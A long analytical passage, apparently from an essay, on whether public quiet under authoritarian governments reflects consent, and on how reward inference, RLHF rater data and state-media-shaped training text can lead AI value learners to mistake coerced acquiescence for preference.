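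Respondents were 4 percentage points less likely to choose a country where they would be richer than most but have no free elections than one where they would be poorer than most but could vote. They gave up other political goods more readily:

- They chose wealth with severe repression of speech and organising about as often as poverty with full civil liberties.
- They were 4 points more likely to choose wealth under a leader who could bypass the courts and legislature than poverty under a leader who could not.

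The result for civil liberties matters because authoritarian governments restrict speech and organising as well as elections. It suggests that many people would accept censorship if it made them rich. It also means that the high price people in Brazil, France and the United States put on elections doesn't measure how much they value liberty in general.

Safety was the only benefit for which respondents would give up elections. They were 5 points more likely to choose a very safe country without free elections than a very dangerous one with them. Chu and colleagues found little difference between their six countries, which is hard to reconcile with the large gaps in the 2026 survey. One team offered respondents sums of money, while the other offered a place among the rich or the poor.

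*Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies. Free and fair elections raised the chance that people chose a country by 16 percentage points, and economic prosperity raised it by 15. People in autocracies did not put more weight on the economy, relative to democracy, than people in newer democracies did. Only people in the oldest democracies in the study, the United States, Britain and Australia, stood out for valuing democracy more. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram, and the samples in some countries overrepresented educated and politically interested people. Crime had no significant effect on choices, perhaps because the country profiles described it as a social problem rather than a personal danger.

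Respondents in all these experiments could refuse safely and knew what each society offered. But their answers had no consequences, and they could not know how it would feel to live without elections for 20 years.

### Growth, freedom and the wish for revolution

MacCulloch and Pezzini's *The Role of Freedom, Growth and Religion in the Taste for Revolution* (2002), which Desai and colleagues cited, examines how prosperity and liberty each affect people's wish to overthrow the system they live under. It uses surveys of 130,000 people in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997, and compares each country with itself over time.

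"The Roles of Freedom, Growth, and Religion in the Taste for Revolution" found that losing one level of freedom, roughly the difference between the United States and Turkey, raised support for revolt by 4 percentage points. Economic growth would have to be 14 percentage points higher to offset that increase. No government can sustain that, so this estimate suggests that growth is a poor substitute for freedom.

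In their later paper, *Money, religion and revolution* (2007), growth has a larger effect. A fall of 4 points in the growth rate raised the probability that a person wanted to revolt by 2.3 points. Combined with the earlier figure for freedom, this implies that about 7 points of extra growth would offset the loss of one level of freedom. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different samples and calculations. But a country that grew at 10% a year, as China did for long periods, instead of 3% would come close to offsetting the loss. In *The Roles of Freedom, Growth, and Religion in the Taste for Revolution* (2010), the published version of the first paper, MacCulloch and Pezzini again found that freedom strongly reduced support for revolution.

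Fear probably makes the effect of freedom look smaller than it is, since people in repressive countries have more reason to hide a wish for revolution. But people in a free country may reject revolution because they can vote the government out, even if they don't value freedom for its own sake. So the exchange rate between growth and freedom measures what keeps people from wanting to revolt, which is not quite the same as what they would choose.

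### Two elections at the end of communism

Elections that follow a long dictatorship have real consequences, and a secret ballot protects the voters. Poland held a partly free election on 4 June 1989, with a second round two weeks later. The Communist Party and its allies had reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house for themselves. The opposition movement Solidarity won all 161 of the other seats, and 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate.

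Voters refused the government most clearly when its candidates ran unopposed. The government put 35 of its leading figures on a national list, and each needed the approval of half the voters. Voters could reject a candidate by crossing out the name, and they rejected 33 of the 35. Still, more than a third of the electorate stayed at home, even though voting was safe and the result mattered.

In East Germany's local elections of May 1989, officials claimed that almost 99% of voters backed the approved candidates. In the country's first free national election, on 18 March 1990, turnout was 93% and the ruling party, under a new name, won 16% of the vote. The 1989 figure was partly fraudulent, but most people had turned out and handed in the approved ballot, so much of that public approval must have been insincere.

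These elections are strong evidence that the earlier quiet was not consent. They are much weaker evidence that people value liberty above prosperity, because neither government was offering prosperity. Poland had a severe economic crisis and very high inflation, and East Germans could see on West German television how much richer their neighbours were. People who voted against the old rulers could expect more liberty and, eventually, more money.

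Many East Germans wanted western incomes. Demonstrators chanted that they would stay if the Deutschmark came and would go to it if it didn't. The conservative alliance that promised rapid unification and the West German currency won 48% of the vote, while Bündnis 90, an alliance of civil rights groups that had helped lead the protests of 1989, won less than 3%. These results don't show that voters chose money over liberty, because the conservatives also supported free elections and a free press.

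Some people later missed life under communism. In a 2009 poll, 49% of eastern Germans said East Germany had had more good sides than bad, and another 8% said life there had been happier and better than in reunified Germany. Many eastern Germans had lost their jobs when state industries collapsed. In Poland, the former communists won the parliamentary election of 1993, and one of them, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, became president in 1995.

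This nostalgia is evidence that people who had lived under both systems valued some of what the old governments provided, such as secure jobs. But Poles brought the former communists back through free elections and voted them out of government again in 1997. When the Pew Research Center surveyed the region in 2019, more than eight in ten people in Poland and eastern Germany approved of the change to a multiparty system, but fewer than half of Russians did. Russians had also lived under both systems, so experience of competitive elections doesn't always lead people to prefer them.

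### Leaving for the West and moving to the Gulf

People who can't vote a government out may be able to leave. About 2.7 million people moved from East Germany, a country of about 18 million, to the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall. Departures fell from about 200,000 in 1960 to roughly 20,000 in 1962, because most people could no longer get out.

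Even before the Wall, people who left East Germany had to give up their homes and jobs and often leave relatives behind. Their departures are therefore good evidence of how strongly they wanted to go, but weaker evidence of why. West Germany was both freer and richer, and some would have left for the wages alone. Several hundred thousand people also moved from West to East during the same period, many for family reasons or because they had failed to settle in the West.

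Migration to the rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf helps separate the desire for prosperity from the desire for liberty, because migrants gain income there without gaining political rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They can't vote in national elections or form parties, and they can lose their residence permits for political activity. Many come from India, where they could vote and criticise the government more freely. Most migrants go by choice, after growing up under a different government, and they often earn several times what they earned at home.

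This is better evidence of a willing trade than the silence of people who have nowhere else to go. Millions of adults have shown that they will live for years without political rights in return for higher pay. But several features of the trade make it smaller than the one in the authoritarian bargain:

- Migrants usually keep their citizenship and can go home, so they give up political rights for a time, while citizens of an autocracy may have no other country where they can exercise them.
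- They would not get a vote in national elections on arrival in most rich democracies either.
- Rich democracies admit few low-paid workers, so many migrants can't choose a place that is both rich and free.

Gallup's worldwide surveys suggest that this last limit matters. People who would like to emigrate name the United States as their preferred destination more often than any other country. A construction worker who moves from Kerala to Dubai has shown a preference for Dubai over Kerala, but might have chosen Chicago over both.

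Some migrants also find it hard to leave once they arrive. Many borrow money to pay recruiters, and sponsorship rules have tied workers to one employer. In 2011 the Emirates made it easier for workers to change employers when their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that earnings then rose and fewer workers left the country. Before the reform, workers accepted lower wages because they had fewer alternatives, much as citizens in the bargain model accept less when a revolt is unlikely to succeed.

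### A popular vote for emergency rule

Voters sometimes choose a leader who has already restricted their liberty. El Salvador had one of the highest murder rates in the world when Nayib Bukele became president in 2019. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, his government declared a state of emergency that suspended several constitutional rights. By the time voters re-elected him in February 2024, the authorities had arrested about 75,000 people, many without evidence that they belonged to a gang. The official murder rate had fallen from more than 35 per 100,000 in 2019 to 2.4. Critics dispute the exact figures but agree that the streets had become far safer.

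Bukele won about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature. Voters had a secret ballot and rival candidates, and they knew what emergency rule was like because they had lived under it for almost two years. The result is therefore much better evidence of a willing trade than the absence of protest would have been.

Salvadorans, however, mainly gained safety in return. Their economy had not grown especially fast. Their choice fits the experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which people would give up elections to escape a very dangerous country but not to become rich. Gangs had also restricted people's liberty for years by extorting money and controlling who could enter a neighbourhood. A shopkeeper who voted for Bukele may have felt freer under the state of emergency than before it.

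Some voters were also trading away other people's liberty. The police mostly arrested young men from poor areas, so an older voter in a wealthier district could gain safety with little risk of being arrested. Families in the poor areas had suffered most from the gangs but also faced more risk of arrest, so their support is stronger evidence that people will risk their own liberty to be safe.

The election was not fully fair either, though that probably doesn't explain Bukele's margin of almost 80 points. The constitution had long barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. He could run only because his allies in the legislature had replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges reinterpreted the ban. His party had also changed the electoral system months before the vote.

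Salvadorans did not vote to give up future elections, either. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six, without a referendum. In a poll by the Central American University that summer, more than half of respondents thought that people who criticised the government were likely to suffer for it. The 2024 vote is therefore better evidence of consent than any silence since, because a leader whom people chose freely can later make it dangerous for them to change their minds.

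### Voters who forgive their own side

Voters in an old democracy can vote against a politician who breaks democratic rules. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans would by asking a nationally representative sample to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom took positions that violated democratic principles. Only about 13% of respondents abandoned a candidate from their own party for this reason, and centrists did so at about four times the rate of people with extreme views. When the candidates held positions typical of their parties, the share willing to put democratic principles above party fell to 3.5%.

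Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. He won the election. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. From the two tests, they concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote.

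Adserà and colleagues think this result is compatible with their finding that Americans would want a huge income rise to give up elections, because the imaginary candidates committed fairly minor violations, while their own experiment removed free elections altogether. A voter may forgive a candidate who closes some polling stations and still refuse to live in a country without elections. But if a politician weakens democracy in small steps, no single step may seem serious enough for voters to reject.

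Van Noort, a researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *January 6 quasi-experiment reveals limited impact of anti-democratic actions*, objected that candidate experiments use modest, hypothetical violations, and that people might react differently to a real threat. His own study used a real, serious violation, the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and still found only a limited effect on loyalty to the Republican Party. This makes it harder to dismiss Graham and Svolik's result on the grounds that their candidates were hypothetical.

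Such voters may not think they are giving up democracy, and people who don't recognise a loss of liberty have not knowingly traded it for prosperity. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes an experiment with nearly 2,000 Poles that examined whether people's own definitions of democracy affected how they judged candidates who violated its rules. Someone who thinks democracy means carrying out the majority's wishes may see a leader who ignores the courts as its defender. Partisanship can also distort these judgements. *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which Americans' views of rule-bending often depended on which party would gain.

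Even voters who recognise a threat to democracy rarely give democracy up for money. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, voters put up with undemocratic conduct to get the party and policies they preferred. Rejecting their own candidate would have meant electing an opponent whose views on taxes or abortion they might detest. Northwestern University's *Financial interests trump democracy* (2026) describes research closer to the supposed bargain, on how willing Americans are to sacrifice democratic principles for financial gain. Age and education predicted people's commitment to those principles far better than ideology did. Nisbet, one of the researchers, said that traditional surveys often misrepresent that commitment because people can praise democracy without giving anything up for it.

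## How reward inference mistakes missing options for preferences

The researchers who asked people to put a price on free elections knew each respondent's options because they had written them. A computer program that learns what people want from their behaviour usually has to rely on a guess about their options. If that guess wrongly includes the option to choose liberty freely, the program will treat acquiescence as consent, much as some commentators do, and assign a precise probability to that wrong conclusion.

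Reward inference uses a person's behaviour or feedback to estimate the reward function they are pursuing, which gives outcomes numerical scores. Engineers need a reward function for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to score as highly as possible. In chess the score is simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no equally obvious score for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, therefore starts with examples of people doing a task and looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour sensible.

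The largest published real-world use of reward inference that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

Economists developed similar methods independently, partly to predict choices that people have never faced. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past sales don't directly show what Danes would buy if the tax fell. Economists estimated preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what Danes would do under a lower one. Predicting whether quiet citizens would choose liberty if they could have it is a similar problem, except that the economists could look up which cars were on sale and what they cost.

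### The formula and its list of options

Many methods of reward inference follow one pattern, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out in general form. They treat what a person did as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards. The usual version of this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model:

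probability of a choice = exp(β × its reward) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best one. If β is 1 and two options are worth 3 and 1, their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the person picks the better option with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%.

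The learner, the program that estimates the reward function, uses this formula to calculate how probable the observed choice would be under each candidate reward function, then updates the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule. The sum in the formula covers every option the person had, including those they turned down, so the learner needs a list of those options. The same act can support opposite conclusions under different lists.

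Sometimes the list of options is explicit, as when someone compares two robot movements on a screen. At other times the learner has to assume it, which Jeon and colleagues call "risky" because a wrong list can lead to worse estimates. In their example, a person switches off a robot when they could have done nothing, which suggests that they disliked what it was about to do. By the same formula, leaving the robot on is evidence that they like what it is doing, but a person who can't reach the switch also leaves it on.

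*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) presents the method closest to inferring a society's values from its quiet. The method infers people's preferences from the condition in which they have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase in a room where people often walk suggests that they took care not to knock it over. The condition of the carpet reveals little about whether they mind walking on carpets, because it would look the same either way. Public quiet is similarly uninformative when supporters and opponents would both stay quiet. The method can account for this only if its model of what people could have done is correct.

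The Boltzmann model also assumes that people know what they value, apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting people's estimates of reward improve with experience. This model would fit Chen and Yang's students in Beijing, who ignored foreign news until small payments led them to try it. A learner using the standard Boltzmann model would have inferred a lasting dislike of foreign news from their early behavior.

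### Peanuts, lava and the worst kind of error

A shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the more expensive one, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a shopper who could not choose a cheaper pack because they had not noticed it on the shelf. The error in the paper's title occurs when the learner assumes a person had different options from those they really had. Censorship can remove a political alternative in the same way, even if nobody would punish people for choosing it.

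Freedman and colleagues classify these errors with a letter and a number. The letter depends on which option the person would like best among their real options and those on the learner's list. It is A if the person could have taken that option and B if it exists only on the learner's list. The number is 1 if the list omits real options, 2 if it includes imaginary ones, and 3 if it does both.

They tested the classes in simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot had 35 steps to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, and its score depended on reaching the goal, the lava it crossed and the time it took. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set. The learner estimated the person's reward function twice, first with the correct list of routes and then with a wrong one. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true reward function,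 when it acted on the second estimate instead of the first.

| Class | Could the person take the best option? | Error in the learner's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds imaginary options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds imaginary options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the wrong list happened to help. Mean regret was nine times as high in B3 as in B2, but the median was zero in every class. The B3 mean is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the largest being 24.7.

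These disasters can happen because, in B3, the person's choice may be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, the simulated person had only two routes, both terrible, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list also included shorter routes with less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long journey through as much lava as possible, when the person wanted the opposite.

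These are early results from a toy problem, with 24 runs per class and a simulated person who never made a mistake. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly drew the lists at random, which is unrealistic. They also tried one plausible human bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and found a regret of 0.666.

Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested these classes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found little earlier research on what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, and set out general conditions under which a learner can tolerate such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

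*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reached a similar theoretical result but a more hopeful practical one. In its experiments, estimates of reward consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to how people really behaved. This gives researchers a reason to improve their models, but it offers little reassurance when a model makes an error as large as assuming that people can choose their government when they can't.

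*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the records lack information that the person had. For example, a doctor's good decision may look poor if the database omits something the doctor saw. The paper's method searches for the smallest changes to the recorded information that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Data on a quiet population may have the same kind of gap if they omit threats that people received.

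### Quiet citizens in the formula

The invented numbers below show how the wrong list of options can turn fear into an apparent love of money. A liberty-lover and a prosperity-lover place these values on three outcomes:

| | Authoritarian bargain | Liberty | Punished protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty-lover | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Prosperity-lover | 3 | 1 | −5 |

The government does not offer liberty, so a citizen can only stay quiet and live under the bargain, or protest and be punished. Suppose β is 1 and all citizens are of the same kind. The learner starts with even odds on which kind that is, then observes quiet citizens.

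If the learner assumes a free choice between the bargain and liberty, it calculates that a prosperity-lover would choose the bargain 88% of the time and a liberty-lover only 12% of the time. One quiet citizen is then enough to raise the probability that the country consists of prosperity-lovers from 50% to 88%. With the true options, both kinds almost always stay quiet, a liberty-lover with probability 99.75% and a prosperity-lover with probability 99.97%. The learner's estimate then hardly moves:

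| Options the learner assumes | Probability of prosperity-lovers after one quiet citizen | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain, liberty | 88% | 99.8% |
| Bargain, liberty, punished protest | 88% | 99.8% |
| Bargain, punished protest (the true options) | 50.1% | 50.2% |

For a country of liberty-lovers, the first row is a class B3 error. The learner's list of options includes liberty, their favorite, which wasn't actually available, and omits punished protest, which was. Because the bargain is the worst option on that list for a liberty-lover, the learner becomes confident that they prefer it to liberty, when the reverse is true. If an AI system acted on this estimate and chose the bargain for people when it could have given them liberty, each liberty-lover would get an outcome worth 1 instead of 3.

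The same assumptions happen to give the right answer in a country of prosperity-lovers. The learner reaches 99.8% in both countries because both are quiet.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a larger list, because this makes class B3 less likely. The second row of the table applies this advice by adding punished protest to the learner's list. The error is now in class B2, which did far less damage in the grid experiments, but the odds are exactly the same. Punished protest is equally terrible for both kinds of citizen, so adding it changes the sum in the formula by the same tiny amount for each. The damage comes from the imaginary option of liberty, which is still on the list.

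*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person trying to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright using a joystick. The controls are so awkward that the person can't help spilling some. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement will learn to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot compare the demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, most of which would have spilled more.

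They prove that, for a perfectly rational person, a learner that overestimates the options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. In a small study with ten students and three tasks, their method estimated people's goals more accurately than one that assumed any movement was possible. The same reasoning applies to the political example. If the learner's list of options contains only the bargain, both kinds of citizen are certain to choose it, so the estimate stays at 50%.

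Even if protest is safe, a citizen may be unable to choose liberty because of the collective-action problem. A learner that models each citizen as individually choosing a political system ignores this.

### Certainty from assumed mistakes

Giving the learner the citizens' true options doesn't entirely solve the problem when it has a lot of data. After observing 1,000 quiet citizens, the learner gives odds of about 8.5 to 1 that they are prosperity-lovers. Each citizen's quiet favours that conclusion by a factor of only 1.002, but the learner multiplies these factors together.

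These odds come entirely from the noise in the Boltzmann model. People of either kind would never protest if they always picked their best option. But in the model they occasionally choose a terrible option by mistake, and liberty-lovers do so more often because they lose less by protesting. The model predicts about 2.5 protesters among 1,000 liberty-lovers and 0.3 among 1,000 prosperity-lovers. A complete absence of protest is therefore more likely among prosperity-lovers, but only if people make mistakes at these rates.

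Changing β shows how much depends on this assumption:

| β | Probability of prosperity-lovers after one quiet citizen, assuming a free choice | Odds on prosperity-lovers after 1,000 quiet citizens, with the true options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | About 17 trillion to 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 8.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.006 to 1 |

When the learner knows people's true options, the same 1,000 quiet people can provide overwhelming evidence of contentment or almost none, depending on β, the level of rationality the learner assumes. Nobody has measured β for citizens who face prison. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful for reward inference and that estimating it from data helps. In the political example, a high β makes the false free-choice model more confident. Once the learner has the right options, however,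 setting β too low does more harm, because the learner then expects opponents to protest by accident and treats the absence of protest as contentment.

### When the learner knows the options

Developers of language models often avoid having to guess what options raters had by asking them to choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the raters' choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options.

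Paired comparisons are better evidence of preference than public silence because the developer supplies both answers, so both options are known to be available. But a rater's choice can have consequences that appear in neither answer. A rater comparing a defence of one-party rule with a criticism of it may worry about who will see the result. The rater is then choosing between a safe option and a risky one, but the reward model treats the choice as a judgement of the two answers.

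Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a formula that can describe this problem, although it was written with inattentive raters in mind:

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × difference in reward

Suppose a rater is fully attentive (attention equals 1) and has no default, meaning no tendency to pick one answer regardless of its merits. The rater privately values the critical answer 1 point more than the loyal one, but fear adds 2 points in favour of the loyal answer. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing the loyal answer are then 2 − 1 = 1, so the rater chooses it 73% of the time. A sincere rater who valued the loyal answer 1 point more would choose it just as often.

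Xing proves that comparisons alone, however many, cannot generally separate reward, attention and defaults. If the default consistently favours one kind of answer, an ordinary reward model can fit the data perfectly and still count the default as part of the reward. Xing's examples are a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Consistent self-censorship would have the same effect.

Other studies have found that raters' choices can be poor evidence of what they value even when nobody threatens them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no real opinion about what they are judging, as Yudin argues of Russians who answer questions about Putin. In two datasets, removing raters who gave inconsistent answers reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by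 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

Tests of consistency are unlikely to detect fear, though. A frightened rater who always picks the approved answer will give the same response next month and under a different wording, and Ghafouri and colleagues count both as signs of a genuine preference. Another of their signs is whether answers predict what people do, but a frightened person may act as cautiously as they answer.

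Raters may not notice when the record of their choice is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, which suggests that a few self-censoring raters would do limited damage. But the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it might miss a larger problem.

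These experiments concern attention, inconsistency and memory, not fear of a government. For many raters, pressure from employers may matter more than pressure from the police. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters are typically paid workers in managed production systems, and proposes as a plausible hypothesis to test that their working conditions could systematically distort the labels. How often raters hide their political views remains unknown.

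### Text that censors have shaped

Language models learn from huge amounts of text before any rater compares their answers. This stage, called pretraining, does not explicitly estimate a reward function, but much of the text comes from governments or from people who wrote under censorship.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the effect of such text in six studies. They first compared Chinese state media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or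 news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this material.

Commercial training data is secret, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included the material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, a model whose parameters are public, additional pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and ordinary web text had smaller effects. The original model answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000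 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

The commercial models showed a pattern that fits this experiment. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

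The models in the published study are now old, but the researchers repeated the comparison with newer ones. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. They have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

The Llama 2 experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause the change, but it probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training, since models respond more strongly to text added late. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and how its answers are moderated, and that these influences are hard to separate. Governments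 can also act on models directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. These rules can make a model withhold information regardless of what was in its training data.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The American broadcaster NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. But a model may reject a specific falsehood and still describe a government more warmly in that government's language.

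Most of the detailed evidence comes from China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles in many languages, should make it easier to look for state media from other countries in training data.

Deleted text may matter as much as the text that governments add, though it is harder to study. The posts that King and colleagues saw Chinese censors leave online would give a model many examples of complaints but few signs that people were ready to act on them. If developers used a model trained on those posts to estimate what Chinese citizens wanted, it might underestimate how much the complaints mattered to them, because the censors had removed the evidence that people cared enough to act.

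This last step is an inference from how censorship works, because Waight and colleagues measured how models describe governments, not how they estimate citizens' values. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so a distorted picture of public opinion in the pretrained model could affect the reward model's scores even if every rater answered honestly.

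## What a value learner can do with coerced data

A program that learns values from behaviour can infer the wrong values from people's acquiescence if it assumes that they could have chosen liberty. One fix is to estimate people's options along with their values. Others are to use better evidence, draw more cautious conclusions, or learn something other than preferences.

### Learning the constraints too

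Constraint inference means working out from people's behaviour what they were unable or forbidden to do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that later work has built on:

1. The learner starts with a known reward function and a map of everything that seems possible.
2. It calculates which routes people would probably take if nothing were forbidden.
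3. It looks for the rule that would forbid the largest share of those expected routes without forbidding any route that somebody actually took.
4. It adds that rule and repeats the process until a further rule would hardly improve the fit.

In a test of the method, the reward function came from recordings of people crossing an empty floor. Sixteen volunteers then walked around an obstacle on the same floor. The learner correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

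The political equivalent of the empty floor is the behaviour of the same people before the repression began. Hong Kong has such a baseline, but China as a whole does not, because its citizens have never chosen their national government. The method also fails if anyone breaks the rule. If even one dissident marches, the learner can't conclude that marching is forbidden. And if the learner may consider any rule, it will infer that everything nobody happened to do is forbidden.

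*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) describes later methods for unpredictable environments, small datasets and "soft" constraints, which people can sometimes break for a penalty. A threat of prison is better described as a soft constraint than as an unbreakable one. But most of these methods still assume that the learner knows the reward. When it has to learn both the reward and the constraints, infinitely many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

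*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a way to learn constraints without examples of people breaking them. The learner generates behaviour that is close to the expert's demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats the expert's not doing it as a sign that something prevented it. This worked well in simulated robot control, mainly with a known reward and near-optimal experts. With a quiet population, the learner could infer from people's quiet that they could not have liberty only if it started with the information that they value it.

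*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports more success in learning from constrained people. A robot arm learned from demonstrators whose controls made them slow and clumsy, and it finished a task in 12 seconds where direct imitation took 100. The robot could work out what the demonstrators were trying to do because they still reached their goal. A citizen who wants free elections but stays quiet never gets close to having one, so their behavior doesn't give a learner the same evidence of what they want.

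The invented country of liberty-lovers or prosperity-lovers shows what a learner can and can't recover. This time the learner doesn't know which kind of people live there or whether they could safely have chosen liberty, so it starts with equal odds on four combinations. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β at 1:

| Quiet citizens observed | Liberty-lovers, liberty available | Prosperity-lovers, liberty available | Liberty-lovers, liberty unavailable | Prosperity-lovers, liberty unavailable |
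|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 4% | 29% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 49% |

After observing 20 quiet citizens, the learner has learned about their constraints but almost nothing about their values. It assigns a 96% probability that liberty was unavailable, but only a 53% probability that these people love prosperity.

Even the learner's confidence about the constraints depends on the assumption that people make mistakes. The formula predicts that 12% of prosperity-lovers would pick liberty by accident if they could, so 20 people in a row not picking it suggests that they can't. If people never make mistakes, the absence of liberty choices fits the last three combinations equally well, and the learner assigns a two-thirds probability to the people being prosperity-lovers. The criminal code and prison records would be a better source of information about the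 constraints than inference from behaviour.

### Content or afraid

Knowing people's options is still not enough, because the learner also has to know how they make decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all their biases and habits. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any wants, given a suitable planner. For example:

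| | What the person wants | How the person decides | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The present government | Acts on what they want | Stays quiet |
| Afraid | A different government | Does whatever seems safest | Stays quiet |

If a frightened person is sensibly weighing the risk of prison, a learner whose model includes the penalty can allow for it. Przeworski describes a harder case, in which obedience has become instinctive. Someone who obeys by instinct might stay quiet for years after the penalty had gone, and a learner built on the assumption that people act on their wants would classify them as content.

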